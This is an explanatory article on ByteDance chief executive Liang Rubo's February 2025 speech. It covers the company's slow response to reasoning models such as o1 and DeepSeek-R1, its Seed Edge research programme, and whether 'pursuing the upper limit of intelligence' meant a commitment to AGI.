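# Liang Rubo's February 2025 all-hands speech at ByteDance: the upper limit of intelligence and AGI

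## Where did ByteDance stand in AI before the speech?

ByteDance is a Beijing-based internet company that owns the short-video app TikTok and its Chinese sibling, Douyin. On 13 February 2025 its chief executive, Liang Rubo, spoke at an all-hands, a company-wide meeting at which he reviews the business and sets priorities. *ByteDance’s Slow AI Response Puts Chinese Internet Giant at a Disadvantage* (Lv, 2025) reports that he told employees ByteDance had responded too slowly to the newest kind of AI model, and that in 2025 it would pursue the upper limits of "intelligence" instead of chasing daily users for any one product. The Chinese phrase 智能上限, "upper limit of intelligence", means the most capable AI that anyone can build. It invites comparison with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though companies define AGI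 in different ways.

ByteDance had done well by focusing on user numbers. It usually measured success by daily active users (DAU), the number of people who use a product on a given day. Its apps draw people back with recommendation engines, programs that predict which video or article a person will want next. Ye (2024) wrote in *TikTok owner ByteDance’s chief warns against mediocrity as AI brings disruption* that many regard ByteDance as the world's leading company on algorithms because of those engines, and that its quick production of mobile apps earned it the nickname "App Factory". But a recommendation engine chooses among things that people have already made. Building software that writes essays or solves mathematics problems is a different task, and ByteDance started on it late.

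Liang founded the company with Zhang Yiming in 2012. Zhang ran it until 2021, when he handed the post of chief executive to Liang, who was then head of human resources and had earlier led research and development. In *A Letter From Yiming* (2021), which announced the change, Zhang worried that he was relying on old ideas and gave machine learning as his example. He had followed the field closely before 2017 but had since mostly bookmarked articles, and he sometimes struggled to keep up in technology meetings. Feng reported in early 2024, in *ByteDance CEO wants to whip employees into shape*, that Zhang had stayed on as an adviser to Liang, a friend since university.

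Two divisions do most of ByteDance's AI work. Seed develops foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that can serve as the basis for many products. Flow builds the products. Seed began in early 2023, after the success of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure*. According to Cheng's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data*, both divisions were created at the end of that year. Both dates may be right if Seed existed as a team for some months before it became a top-level unit.

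Flow and ByteDance's language-model work were not very separate at first. When Flow appeared in November 2023, its head, Zhu Wenjia, also ran the language-model work, according to *China’s ByteDance Sets Up New Division Focusing on AI Applications* (Liao and Zhu, 2023). Liao and Zhu reported that the language-model team was part of the company's search division and had around ten employees, though that number may date from the previous February, when recruiting started. Flow drew other key staff from Douyin and from Lark, ByteDance's workplace software.

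Flow's main product was Doubao, an AI assistant for the Chinese market that runs on models of the same name. The overseas version was called Cici and is now called Dola, according to The Star's *All-in on AI* (2026). Doubao and Cici both came out in the second half of 2023. The search company Baidu had released its chatbot that March, and the e-commerce group Alibaba had released its own in April.

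### The speech of January 2024

Liang had scolded his staff over AI once before, at an online all-hands on 30 January 2024, when he warned that ByteDance was in danger of becoming mediocre. The South China Morning Post's *ByteDance CEO berates staff for reacting too slowly to ChatGPT* reports that the company posted excerpts on social media the next day, so the wording of the 2024 speech is fairly reliable.

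Liang used "mediocrity" to mean inefficiency, sluggishness and low standards, according to Lv (2024) in *ByteDance Is Becoming Mediocre, CEO Says*. The workforce had grown from 10,000 to more than 100,000 between 2019 and 2021, and efficiency had suffered. He cited a former employee who claimed to have done six months' worth of ByteDance work in one month at his new company. In another case, staff estimated that a task would take 1,000 man-days, but an in-depth review cut that to 15, according to Lim (2024) in *ByteDance CEO is mad at his employees for missing the AI wave*.

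Liang also faulted the company for not noticing what was happening outside it, and he used AI as evidence. Ye quotes him complaining that GPT, the family of OpenAI language models behind ChatGPT, had not come up in the company's half-yearly technology review until 2023, although GPT-1 dated from 2018. The South China Morning Post and Lim instead report him complaining that staff began to discuss ChatGPT itself only in 2023. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so the delay could have been as short as a few weeks in their version, compared with about five years in Ye's. Ye's version is the direct quotation, and it better explains Liang's anger.

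It also fits what Liang went on to say about competitors. According to Ye's report, the companies with better models had created them between 2018 and 2021. In Lv's slightly different version, the language-model start-ups then doing well had existed as early as 2018. Liang added that good start-up teams spot new projects on the code-sharing site GitHub at once and then try to buy them or work with them. Lv's report on the February 2025 speech contains nearly the same comparison with start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021. Either Liang repeated himself or the newer report includes material from the older speech, so January 2024 is the safer date for the comparison.

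In November 2025, Yang Zhenyuan, ByteDance's technical vice president, recalled that the company had trained its own language model in 2021 but had not pursued it. If so, some people inside ByteDance understood the technology two years before it came up in the half-yearly review, but the company was not convinced that it was worth pursuing. Inattention would then not fully explain ByteDance's slow start.

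On its face, the 2024 speech committed ByteDance to rather little on AI. A person at the meeting told Feng that the priorities were to enhance the sense of crisis, take on more social responsibility and focus on a few key businesses. AI was not one of the priorities. The scolding was not unusual either. Caixin Global's *ByteDance Was Late to AI Party, CEO Says in All-Hands Meeting* (2024) set it beside similar warnings from Jack Ma of Alibaba and Richard Liu of the retailer JD.com.

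Over the following weeks, ByteDance made AI a priority and advertised more than 300 jobs in generative AI, over 100 of them in language models, according to the South China Morning Post's *AI takes priority at TikTok owner ByteDance*. In February, Kelly Zhang stepped down as chief executive of Douyin to spend more time on CapCut, the company's video-editing app. She said she did so because AI would "substantially disrupt content creation", according to The Star's *ByteDance adds video generator to China’s most popular AI chatbot Doubao* (2024).

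### A popular chatbot and doubts about chatbots

Doubao grew quickly. Jane Zhang (2024) reported in *TikTok-owner ByteDance takes the lead in the race* that by May 2024 it had overtaken Baidu's Ernie Bot in popularity. In September it had 7.6 million daily active users, compared with about 1.3 million for Kimi, the assistant of the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. KrASIA's *As chatbots fall short, ByteDance bets on Dreamina* cites these figures from the Chinese outlet LatePost. By November Doubao had nearly 60 million monthly active users (people who open the app at least once a month), making it second in the world after ChatGPT, according to Feng and Jiang in *ByteDance to expand popular chatbot but sees AI video as more important*.

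In an internal memo setting out his objectives for the fourth quarter of 2024, Liang wrote that ByteDance would keep widening its lead in its main generative AI applications and would strengthen several specialised fields, according to employees who described the memo to Feng and Jiang. Both aims concern products, and the lines that employees passed on include no target for how capable the underlying models should become.

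At about the same time, the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr reported, from unnamed insiders, that ByteDance's leaders had become less enthusiastic about chatbots in general and preferred AI video. KrASIA's English version of the report gives their reasons. Doubao's users opened it on only two or three days a week, sent five or six messages a day, and spent around two minutes per session. Those numbers had barely changed in a year, even as the number of users grew, and data on Kimi and Ernie Bot suggested that the problem was common to chatbots in general. Management had also concluded that Chinese users were unlikely to pay for subscriptions. Short, infrequent visits leave little room for advertising, while every additional user adds to the cost of running the models.

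So the leadership treated the chatbot as a transitional product. The insiders said it had moved resources towards Dreamina, known in China as Jimeng, which combines tools for generating images and video with a community where people post the results. The leadership wanted to make it the "TikTok of the AI era". ByteDance did not confirm any of this, and the memo's talk of extending existing leads suggests that the chief executive was not giving up on Doubao. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can defend its lead in one product while it bets on another. They also share a standard of judgement. The insiders' case against chatbots was based on frequency of use, session length and revenue, which are the usual measures of a social media app. The reported reasoning does not include the possibility that a smarter model might have changed how long people stayed and what they used the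 assistant for.

ByteDance thought it had caught up on model quality. At the end of December 2024, it announced that the latest Doubao model fully matched GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model, and did better in mathematics and professional knowledge, at an eighth of the price. Pandaily reported the claim in *The Doubao Large Model Releases Technological Advancements in Various Fields*. But OpenAI had shown a much stronger kind of model than GPT-4o three months earlier.

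### o1, DeepSeek-R1 and the loss of the lead

That model was o1, which OpenAI released in an early version on 12 September 2024. It was a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a long chain of thought before it answers. The term "chain of thought" comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which defined it as "a series of intermediate reasoning steps". In a standard illustration, reproduced in *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Roger has five tennis balls and buys two more cans of three balls each, and the model is asked how many he has now. An ordinary language model may simply produce a number. With a chain of thought, it first writes that Roger started with five balls, that two cans of three make six, and that five and six make eleven, before giving its answer.

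Wei and colleagues got this behaviour by prompting the model with a few worked examples before the question, which it imitated. With eight examples, a large Google model reached the best score then known on a standard set of school mathematics problems. OpenAI went further and trained o1 to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, receives a reward for the good ones and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to them. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how o1 learned to break hard steps into easier ones, catch its own mistakes and try another approach when the first was failing.

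On the 2024 exams of the AIME, a competition for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. OpenAI also found that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question. This gave developers a second way to make models more capable, besides training them on more text. A model that matched GPT-4o in December was therefore a generation behind.

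OpenAI did not show users o1's raw chains of thought, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Rivals had to work out the training for themselves. DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, did so and published its method. Mo and Goh report in *TikTok owner ByteDance, DeepSeek lead Chinese push in AI reasoning* that DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 as an open-source model on 20 January 2025 and said it rivalled o1 on several benchmarks.

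The technical paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the model's training. An earlier version, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, the researchers therefore began with a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. Next they sampled the model's answers, kept the good ones and trained it further on a mixture of reasoning and other material so it could also write well. A final round of reinforcement learning made it more helpful and less likely to cause harm, and further improved its reasoning.

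ByteDance released Doubao-1.5-pro two days after R1 and said that it beat o1 on the AIME. Mo and Goh put the price per million tokens, the word fragments by which developers bill for text, at 438 yuan for o1, 16 for R1 and 2 for the basic version of Doubao-1.5-pro. The day after the Doubao release, ByteDance announced Seed Edge, a long-term programme of AGI research. Moonshot AI and two other Chinese firms also released reasoning models in those weeks, but DeepSeek got the attention. Liang told staff in February that ByteDance had not moved fast enough after o1.

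DeepSeek launched its free app on 11 January. On 27 January it was the most downloaded free app in Apple's Chinese and American stores, and on 28 January it passed Doubao in use, according to Lv. TrendForce's *China’s DeepSeek Hits 20M Daily Active Users, Reaching 40% of ChatGPT’s Base* (2025) reports 22.15 million daily active users for DeepSeek 21 days after launch and 17 million for Doubao. KrASIA's *DeepSeek hit 33.7 million users in January* gives almost the same DeepSeek figure as an average for January. That is hard to believe because the app drew most of its attention after the 20th. TrendForce's interpretation, that DeepSeek reached this level at the end of the month, is more likely.

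Doubao's daily use more than doubled between September and January, if the figures for those months are comparable, but DeepSeek still overtook it. It is less clear from these numbers whether DeepSeek did so inside China, since KrASIA puts about 70% of DeepSeek's users abroad. That would leave it roughly 7 million daily users at home, well short of Doubao. The claim that DeepSeek had also become Chinese consumers' favourite rests on data from a different tracker, QuestMobile, which the South China Morning Post cites as showing that DeepSeek passed Doubao in daily users in late January. Doubao was still far ahead in monthly users, with 78.6 million in January to DeepSeek's 33.7 million.

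## What did Liang say, and how was it reported?

Liang addressed the staff sixteen days after DeepSeek's app passed Doubao. Unlike in 2024, no transcript or official excerpt has come to light, so this account of his remarks relies on press reports, many of them second-hand. The fullest English account, by Lv for the Chinese business news service Yicai, came out on Monday 17 February and dates the meeting to 13 February. The South China Morning Post, which took Liang's remarks from the Shanghai news site The Paper, wrote at about the end of that week that he had spoken "last week". Pandaily's *ByteDance's All-In Strategy on AI Development* summarises a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost and gives the date of the all-hands only as February.

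Lv reports that executives also gave updates on businesses other than AI. Douyin's shopping arm had handled nearly 3.5 trillion yuan of sales in 2024, which made it third in its industry. TikTok was still growing in Southeast Asia, and the company was looking for a solution for TikTok's operations in the United States. None of the three accounts indicates how much of the meeting was spent on AI.

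### The argument about o1

Liang spoke directly about the excitement over DeepSeek. In Lv's account, he told staff that R1's long chain of thought was not an industry first, because OpenAI had released a model that worked this way the previous September. He said ByteDance recognised that the technology had shifted but responded too slowly, and that it could have achieved similar results earlier if it had been more attentive. The South China Morning Post reports the same argument, including the slow response, but not the claim about earlier results.

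In this argument, the fact that DeepSeek had not invented the method makes things worse for ByteDance. If R1 had rested on an idea that nobody outside DeepSeek had seen, ByteDance could have said it was taken by surprise. But o1 had been public for four months, and ByteDance had as much notice of it as every other developer in China.

Liang's criticism also differed from the one he made in January 2024, when the South China Morning Post quoted him as faulting staff for "not being sensitive enough" to new technology. In 2025 he said that ByteDance had seen the change but had still been slow. Following research more closely helps a company that misses new developments, but it won't help much if the company sees them and doesn't act. In that case, the problem is more likely to be what its managers reward. Lv's phrase about being "more attentive" makes this distinction a little less clear, though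 it may only mean that ByteDance should have put more effort into reasoning.

DeepSeek's timetable suggests that ByteDance could have done it sooner. DeepSeek released a preview of R1 in November 2024, about two months after OpenAI's early version of o1. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the preview performed comparably to the early o1 and, unlike o1, displayed its reasoning steps. Anyone could try it free on the web, up to 50 messages a day. DeepSeek did this with a technical team of fewer than 200 people, by Pandaily's figure, while ByteDance's AI organisation had nearly 2,500. OpenAI had made its method harder to copy by hiding o1's raw reasoning, but evidently a good team that wanted to copy it could still do so without great difficulty.

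The argument has trouble explaining what happened in January, though. Doubao-1.5-pro, which ByteDance claimed beat o1 on the AIME, came out only two days after the full version of R1. The headline of Mo and Goh's report that day named ByteDance ahead of DeepSeek as a leader of the Chinese push into reasoning. A two-day delay cannot be why DeepSeek became famous and Doubao's new model did not. Even counting from the November preview, ByteDance was about two months behind, a short time in most industries. Perhaps Doubao's model was less impressive in use than on the AIME, or perhaps Liang was judging by how much attention each release got. None of the accounts reports him mentioning Doubao-1.5-pro.

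So something besides speed must account for DeepSeek's reception. Wu (2025), in *DeepSeek引发的AI创新和开源生态发展的思考*, an article in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, credits DeepSeek with opening a Chinese path to innovation in two ways. DeepSeek made models cheap to train and run, which weakened the power of whoever controls the most advanced chips. It also released its whole range of models openly, so that organisations in any industry could run them on their own machines. Liang's argument, as the press reported it, mentions neither point.

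Cost is the less serious omission, because a low price alone would not have made R1 stand out from Doubao. The basic version of Doubao-1.5-pro was already cheaper for developers than R1, and large Chinese companies had been cutting prices for months. According to a Reuters report carried by DW (2025), an earlier DeepSeek model set off a price war in May 2024 at one yuan per million tokens, after which Alibaba's cloud division cut some of its prices by up to 97%. DeepSeek may still have had a real advantage in efficiency, since a large company can sell below cost for a long time.

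Open release is harder to leave out. Because DeepSeek gave its models away, other companies could build products on them, and Pandaily reports that Tencent, one of ByteDance's largest rivals, gained an unexpected surge of AI users by doing so. If ByteDance had followed o1 faster and matched it in November with a closed model, it would have had an earlier success and probably some good headlines, but hospitals, banks and competitors would not have been installing its model. Liang's reported account covers how to build such a model sooner, but not whether to release it openly.

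In a rare interview in July 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued that China's technology giants might be poorly suited to the future of AI. According to DW, he contrasted their high costs and top-down management with DeepSeek's lean operation and looser style, and said that large foundation models needed continuous innovation, which the giants could sustain only to a limited extent. He was describing his own company's advantages, which is a reason to discount this somewhat. But others were saying similar things in the weeks before the ByteDance meeting. On 26 January the founder of the firm Shixiang gathered dozens of researchers, investors and practitioners for a private discussion of DeepSeek. The newsletter ChinaTalk translated the published notes, titled "Vision Trumps Technology".

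Liang Rubo's reported diagnosis contains nothing about management style. His remedy does, at least indirectly, since it changes what counts as success.

### The goals for 2025

According to Pandaily's summary of LatePost, ByteDance set three AI goals for the year: to explore the upper limits of intelligence, investigate new forms of interaction, and strengthen "network effects". Lv gives the same three elements, but says ByteDance would focus on the upper limits of intelligence, and that this "will include" exploring new interactions and enhancing "economies of scale". A manager could fairly treat the goals as equals in Pandaily's version, but in Lv's the pursuit of intelligence comes first and the other two serve it. Lv's order fits better with what Liang reportedly said about user numbers, but both accounts are brief summaries in translation, and "include" may be an editor's way of joining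 two sentences.

The reported phrase for the main goal is reliable, and ByteDance's managers still use it. *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026) reports that Zhu Wenjia, by then one of Seed's managers, spoke of 智能上限 ("the upper limit of intelligence") at a public event in December 2026.

In Lv's words, Liang said ByteDance would pursue intelligence "rather than chasing the daily active users of any specific product", such as Doubao. He said this would encourage more experiments and keep the company from overlooking critical technological milestones.

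Lv does not explain how a user target leads people to overlook a milestone, but one plausible reason is that a team responsible for daily users will prefer changes that bring people back this month. A reasoning model does poorly by that measure because it makes users wait, each answer costs more to produce, and the improvement shows mainly on difficult questions, which most people seldom ask a chat app. Such a team could understand o1 and still leave it for later. This would explain how ByteDance could notice the change and still follow it slowly, which inattention would not explain.

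DeepSeek's reasoning model drew users so fast that Doubao, which had led the Chinese market by daily users in the last quarter of 2024, fell behind. Daily active users (DAU) did eventually reflect the importance of reasoning, but only after a competitor had built the model and ByteDance could no longer be first. The case against DAU as a target is therefore mostly about timing, and a company can accept it and still track DAU closely as an outcome.

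Liang's reported words are compatible with that. He ruled out chasing the daily users of any particular product, which is narrower than giving up on growth, and people at ByteDance could still want a billion users. Under that approach, Seed's researchers would not have to justify a new model by what it did for Doubao, and the company could let one app stagnate while it tried another.

The accounts contain very little about new forms of interaction, and neither gives an example. Pandaily calls them "UI interaction forms", where UI means user interface. The aim follows from the doubts that ByteDance's leaders reportedly had about chatbots in late 2024. If people don't much like typing questions into a box, a cleverer model may not bring them back, and someone has to find another way for them to use it.

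The remaining goal is the one on which the translations disagree, and they disagree about the economics. Suppose that a model costs *F* to train, that *N* people use it, and that serving each of them costs *c*. The cost per user is then

*F*/*N* + *c*.

Economies of scale make this number fall as *N* grows, because the training bill is spread over more people. A large operator may also reduce *c* by keeping its servers busy or buying chips in bulk. Network effects make a service more valuable to each person because other people use it too. Douyin has strong network effects, since more viewers attract more people who make videos, and more videos attract more viewers. Private conversations with an assistant have weak network effects, since one person's conversation doesn't improve when a stranger has another, unless the company uses both to improve the model.

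The most likely Chinese original is 规模效应 (literally "scale effect"), the ordinary business term for costs that fall with size, which people also use loosely for any advantage of being big. One translator could have rendered it as "economies of scale" and another as "network effects". The exact term for network effects, 网络效应, is unlikely to have been translated as "economies of scale". This is an inference from two English versions, and Liang's own wording remains unconfirmed. He could also have meant scale as AI researchers use the word, which is training with more computing power and data. 邓 and 张 report that Zhu called that kind of scaling a necessary condition for reaching the upper limit of intelligence, but Zhu used the English word for it, and neither account of the 2025 speech suggests that Liang meant it.

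On either translation, the goal requires a great many users, because *F*/*N* shrinks only if *N* grows, and a network effect depends on a growing network. Liang therefore told staff not to chase the users of any one product while also setting a goal that requires a mass audience. The two are compatible if capable models come first and the audience follows, as had just happened with DeepSeek. But the goals as reported would not help a manager choose, in a given month, between a research experiment and a promotion for Doubao.

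Royle (2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder has since claimed his company grew to a value of $60 billion without a single KPI (key performance indicator), a number managers use to judge staff. ByteDance's usual KPI was daily active users, so Liang's new rule was a step towards the way DeepSeek worked, although he doesn't make that comparison in any report. ByteDance had gone further a few weeks earlier, when it set up its long-term research programme, Seed Edge, and exempted the programme's staff from performance reviews and quarterly objectives, according to 邓 and 张.

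### From "sense of crisis" to "pragmatic romance"

Liang also changed the company's slogan for the year. In 2024, his top priorities began with a stronger "sense of crisis", and Feng reports that Liang urged employees to stay "always day one", as if ByteDance were still a start-up. Lv writes that in 2025 Liang returned to "pragmatic romance", an expression the founder Zhang Yiming introduced at an anniversary celebration in 2019.

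The timing seems odd, because ByteDance had more reason to talk of a crisis in February 2025, when its main AI product had just been overtaken, than in January 2024. Lv does not record Liang's explanation, if he gave one. One plausible reason is that alarm discourages the sort of research he was asking for. Frightened managers protect the numbers their superiors look at, and an experiment that may come to nothing is easy to cut. On this reading, Liang used "romance" to encourage people to try for something distant and "pragmatic" to remind them that the company expects it to work eventually.

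The slogan also renewed attention to Zhang. Pandaily reported that he had returned to "startup mode", often meeting AI researchers and studying technical papers with the help of a dedicated team. It is not known whether he contributed to the slogan.

### How far the accounts can be trusted

| Account | Date | Basis for Liang's remarks | Emphasis | In its version of the speech | Missing from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
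| Lv, for Yicai | 17 February 2025 | Names no source | ByteDance's slowness and the disadvantage it caused | o1 argument, all three goals, the reason for not chasing DAU, "pragmatic romance" | Open release and research culture |
| South China Morning Post, in The Korea Times | About 20 February 2025 | The Paper | Reorganisation of Seed and a senior hire from Google | o1 argument, up to the slow response | Goals, DAU, slogan |
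| Pandaily | Undated | LatePost | The breadth of ByteDance's spending on AI | Three goals | Self-criticism, DAU, slogan |

Any one of these reports, read alone, would give a skewed idea of the speech. The South China Morning Post's story gives the speech a few lines as background to Wu Yonghui's arrival from Google, and the company appears to be reorganising under pressure. The Korea Times printed a shortened version of that story and referred readers to the Post for the rest, so the gaps may come from its editors' cuts. Pandaily presents a confident company that invests in every direction "without overlooking any possibilities". Liang reportedly told staff nearly the opposite, that ByteDance had missed a very important possibility.

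The o1 argument and the goals each appear in two of the accounts. That is some reassurance, but Lv names no source, and Yicai and The Paper may have worked from the same notes. Only Lv reports the reason for not chasing daily users and the phrase "pragmatic romance". Both English texts that include the goals contain errors. Lv converts Douyin's 3.5 trillion yuan of sales into $482.5 million, which is a thousand times too small, and Pandaily dates Wu's arrival to February 2024, a year before the Post reported it as news. These errors do not discredit the substance, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on any single English word in either text.

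There is a more serious doubt about the start of Lv's report, which dates two remarks to 13 February 2025 without qualification, although both are familiar from the January 2024 speech. One is the comparison with start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021, and the other is the complaint that ByteDance's technology review did not take up GPT until 2023.

Both suit the earlier occasion better. In early 2024 a delay that had ended in 2023 was still recent, and the start-ups Liang had in mind were ahead of ByteDance. By February 2025 the company that caused the most worry was DeepSeek. Royle, writing in August 2026, said it rose from obscurity in "just three years", so it was not among the firms that began work between 2018 and 2021. The complaint also conflicts with the rest of the 2025 speech, in which ByteDance recognised a new technology and then moved too slowly. Neither the Post's story nor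 Pandaily's includes the complaint.

However, chief executives do repeat themselves, and Liang may have reminded staff of last year's criticism before adding this year's. The available reports do not show whether he did.

The answer affects how one reads the whole article, because the doubtful lines are the basis for its opening claim that ByteDance was slower than start-ups to see the opportunity in language models and suffered for it. The headline would have fit the Bloomberg story that Caixin Global ran a year earlier almost as well, since that story was about a company that had missed the first wave of generative AI. The passage on o1 supports a narrower criticism, that ByteDance responded too slowly in the last months of 2024 to a change it had already recognised.

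## Was the upper limit of intelligence a commitment to AGI?

Two English accounts of ByteDance's AI goals for 2025, by Lv and Pandaily, mention the upper limits of intelligence, but neither has Liang using the term AGI on 13 February. Both are short summaries, though, and Liang may have used the term in a sentence that the reporters left out. He did talk about AGI at the company's mid-year all-hands in August 2026, yet a two-paragraph news flash on that meeting, 华尔街见闻's *字节举行年中全员会 梁汝波：接受短期落后 坚持大模型自研* (2026), covers only his remarks on products and on the gap with foreign models.

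The connection between Liang's phrase and AGI therefore depends on other evidence. Some of it dates from three weeks before the speech, when ByteDance launched its research programme Seed Edge. The rest dates from December 2026, when Zhu Wenjia, the Seed manager responsible for the later stages of model training, used both terms in one sentence.

### Seed Edge

ByteDance announced the programme on 23 January 2025. The launch post, ByteDance Seed's *Embarking on the Unknown Frontiers of AI* (2025), gives the aim as "breakthroughs in general intelligence". The English version does not use the abbreviation AGI, but press reports did so at once. Lv's *ByteDance Sets Up AGI Research Team, Report Says* drew on the Chinese outlet LatePost and defined AGI as AI that aims to mimic the cognitive abilities of the human brain. TechNode, also drawing on LatePost, described the programme as a move towards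 AGI. Both reports stayed close to the post's meaning, since "general intelligence" in an AI developer's research plan almost certainly means AGI.

The speech cannot have caused Seed Edge, which was three weeks old by then. DeepSeek-R1 probably didn't cause it either, because R1 came out only three days before the announcement and ByteDance already had research topics and a recruitment page ready. The post mentions o1 but not DeepSeek. According to TechNode, Seed Edge departed from ByteDance's earlier strategy of developing models quickly with fewer resources. So when Liang told staff in February that he wanted more experiments, one part of the company had already started to work that way. Lv reported in January that the founder, Zhang Yiming, had been encouraging AI researchers to take up fundamental topics, which suggests that the idea did not start with Liang.

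ByteDance offered the researchers protection through a separate supply of computing power and a longer evaluation period. In most AI companies, a researcher with an odd idea competes for chips with the team that has to deliver the next model, and usually loses. Under half-yearly reviews, a researcher on a two-year project would go through three reviews with nothing finished to show, and would be sensible to choose an easier project.

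ByteDance Seed's *Seed Edge* page, as it stood in November 2026, confirms the programme's exemption from set objectives and half-yearly reviews. ByteDance also promises "extended evaluation cycles" there, so it still judges the work eventually. Neither page gives the number of researchers or chips, which matters for judging commitment because a small group with generous terms could be a side project.

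The launch post lists five directions for research.

ByteDance took o1 as proof that the approach to reasoning worked, but wrote that the research was still at an early stage. It wanted to try using as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pre-training (initial training on huge amounts of data), and to alternate between the two. It also wanted the benefit of extra thinking time to carry over to other kinds of problem. A model that does better at olympiad mathematics when it thinks for an hour may not do any better on a rental contract with the same extra time.

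The work on perception aimed to have models learn directly from the world rather than through language. Anyone who sees a glass sliding towards the edge of a table can tell what is about to happen, but a model trained only on text can learn about falling glasses only from what people have written. ByteDance proposed to compress raw data from the real world into a model of how things behave, and to use the same internal representation for understanding and generating.

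ByteDance wanted to design the model with the coming hardware in mind. Hardware affects how well a design works: the transformer, used in most current language models, is efficient in large part because it suits graphics chips. If the next generation of chips multiplies numbers very fast but fetches them from memory slowly, a model that uses each number several times before fetching another would run well, while an older design would leave the chips idle during fetches.

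Its plans for new learning methods were the most radical. Language models learn by predicting the next token, and a procedure called back-propagation traces each error back through the model to calculate how to adjust its internal numbers. ByteDance wanted something more efficient than either. There is room for improvement, since a model trained from scratch needs many pictures to learn to recognise a giraffe, while a child can usually do it after seeing a single picture.

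The last direction was to find another way to scale, beyond more pre-training and longer reasoning. One possibility is to scale experience. A new employee gets better at a job over several months of doing it, and if an AI agent improved the same way, developers could make it more capable by letting it work for longer.

By November 2026 the programme's page listed four areas. The headings now included AI agents and no longer included learning methods or the next scaling direction, though some of the old topics remained under other names. The page also shows two results, Ouro and EdgeBench. Ouro, which Seed Edge researchers released in October 2025, is a set of small models that pass their data through the same layers repeatedly. 邓 and 张 write that interest in the method grew after reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a similar design. Zhu dates Seed's first work on such looped models to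 2024, however, so Seed Edge does not deserve all the credit. EdgeBench, published in July 2026, uses very long tasks to measure how well agents learn from their surroundings.

### Two readings of the phrase

Liang's phrase could be a promise to build AGI, or a rule that making models more capable takes priority over growing products.

The launch post gives some support to reading the phrase as a commitment to AGI. ByteDance mentioned the boundaries of intelligence five times in the post, which described a programme whose stated aim was general intelligence. Three weeks later, Liang told staff to pursue the upper limits of intelligence. The two expressions are probably related.

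Zhu's speech is the more direct evidence. In the full text printed in 凤凰网科技's *字节Seed首次披露AGI路线* (2026), he said that AGI, if achieved, could help cure diseases and reveal new laws of physics, and that ByteDance had therefore chosen to join the AGI wave and pursue the upper limit of intelligence. Seed published the speech on its official account, as 王 (2026) notes in *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！*, so it was more than a manager's private opinion. But Zhu spoke 22 months after Liang. By then, as he told his audience, AI had gone from olympiad gold medals to the Riemann hypothesis in little more than a year, and AGI was much easier for a company to talk about. His sentence is good evidence of what the phrase meant at ByteDance in late 2026, but weaker evidence of what Liang meant by it.

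Even Zhu does not use "the upper limit of intelligence" and "AGI" as synonyms. He lists the upper limit of models' intelligence, along with the spread of AI through industry, among several things still to be opened up as AGI develops. He also says that small models have a low upper limit on rare and difficult tasks, and he refers to the upper limit of a robot's brain. In those places, the phrase is ordinary engineering talk for the best a system can do.

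Other Chinese developers talk this way too. According to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*, Tang Jie of the AI company Zhipu has described the "upper bound of intelligence" as moving from perception to understanding and reasoning, with AGI as the next step. Tang thus treats AGI as a stage that AI reaches as the bound rises.

The wording of the February speech favours reading the goal as a rule about priorities. Liang contrasted it with chasing daily users, and the reasons that Lv reports concerned how teams should work. It was also a goal for one year. A company can set priorities for a year and then revise them, but nobody at ByteDance is reported to have expected AGI by December 2025. Liang's later statements also rank priorities. 快科技's *字节跳动梁汝波：攀登AI高峰是字节当下最重要的事情* (2026) reports that he said in a June 2026 video address that ByteDance had narrowed its range of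 businesses to concentrate on AI, and within AI on making its models more capable. The article does not mention AGI. It adds that the previous January he had named the Doubao and Dola assistant as the short-term "peak", so a product could become the top priority again.

The two goals also differ logically, because AGI is a threshold and the upper limit of intelligence is a maximum. OpenAI, for instance, defines AGI as autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks, and one could in principle check whether a system meets that definition. The upper limit is the most capable AI that anyone can build. If it lies above the AGI threshold, a company must pass AGI to reach it, which makes Liang's goal the more ambitious one. But nobody knows where the upper limit is, so "pursuing" it commits a company only to trying to build more capable AI. ByteDance could keep that commitment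 for ten years without reaching AGI.

The Chinese phrase 智能上限 also lacks the word 通用 ("general"), the G in AGI. A model that proves hard theorems but cannot plan a train journey would not be AGI on any common definition, though it might well raise the upper limit of intelligence, at least in mathematics.

Neither Lv nor Pandaily reports a test, a definition or a date for reaching the limit, and Zhu gave none in a much longer speech. ByteDance has come closest to measuring a ceiling with EdgeBench, where it found that agents' learning follows what it calls a log-sigmoid pattern. The usual curve of that kind is

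*s*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + (*t*₀/*t*)^*k*),

where *s* is the agent's score after an amount of experience *t*, *t*₀ is the experience it needs to get halfway to its ceiling, *k* sets how steeply it improves, and *L* is the ceiling. If ByteDance's curve has this form, *L* is an upper limit that researchers can estimate. But it is the limit of one agent on one set of tasks, and a better agent would have a different one.

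On balance, Liang's reported remarks in February 2025 are better read as a rule about priorities than as a commitment to AGI. This reading explains why he mentioned daily users, and it assumes nothing beyond what was reported. ByteDance did want to build AGI, as Seed Edge shows, and Liang surely knew that when he spoke, but there is no sign that he used the speech to commit the whole company to it.

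### DeepSeek's stated goal

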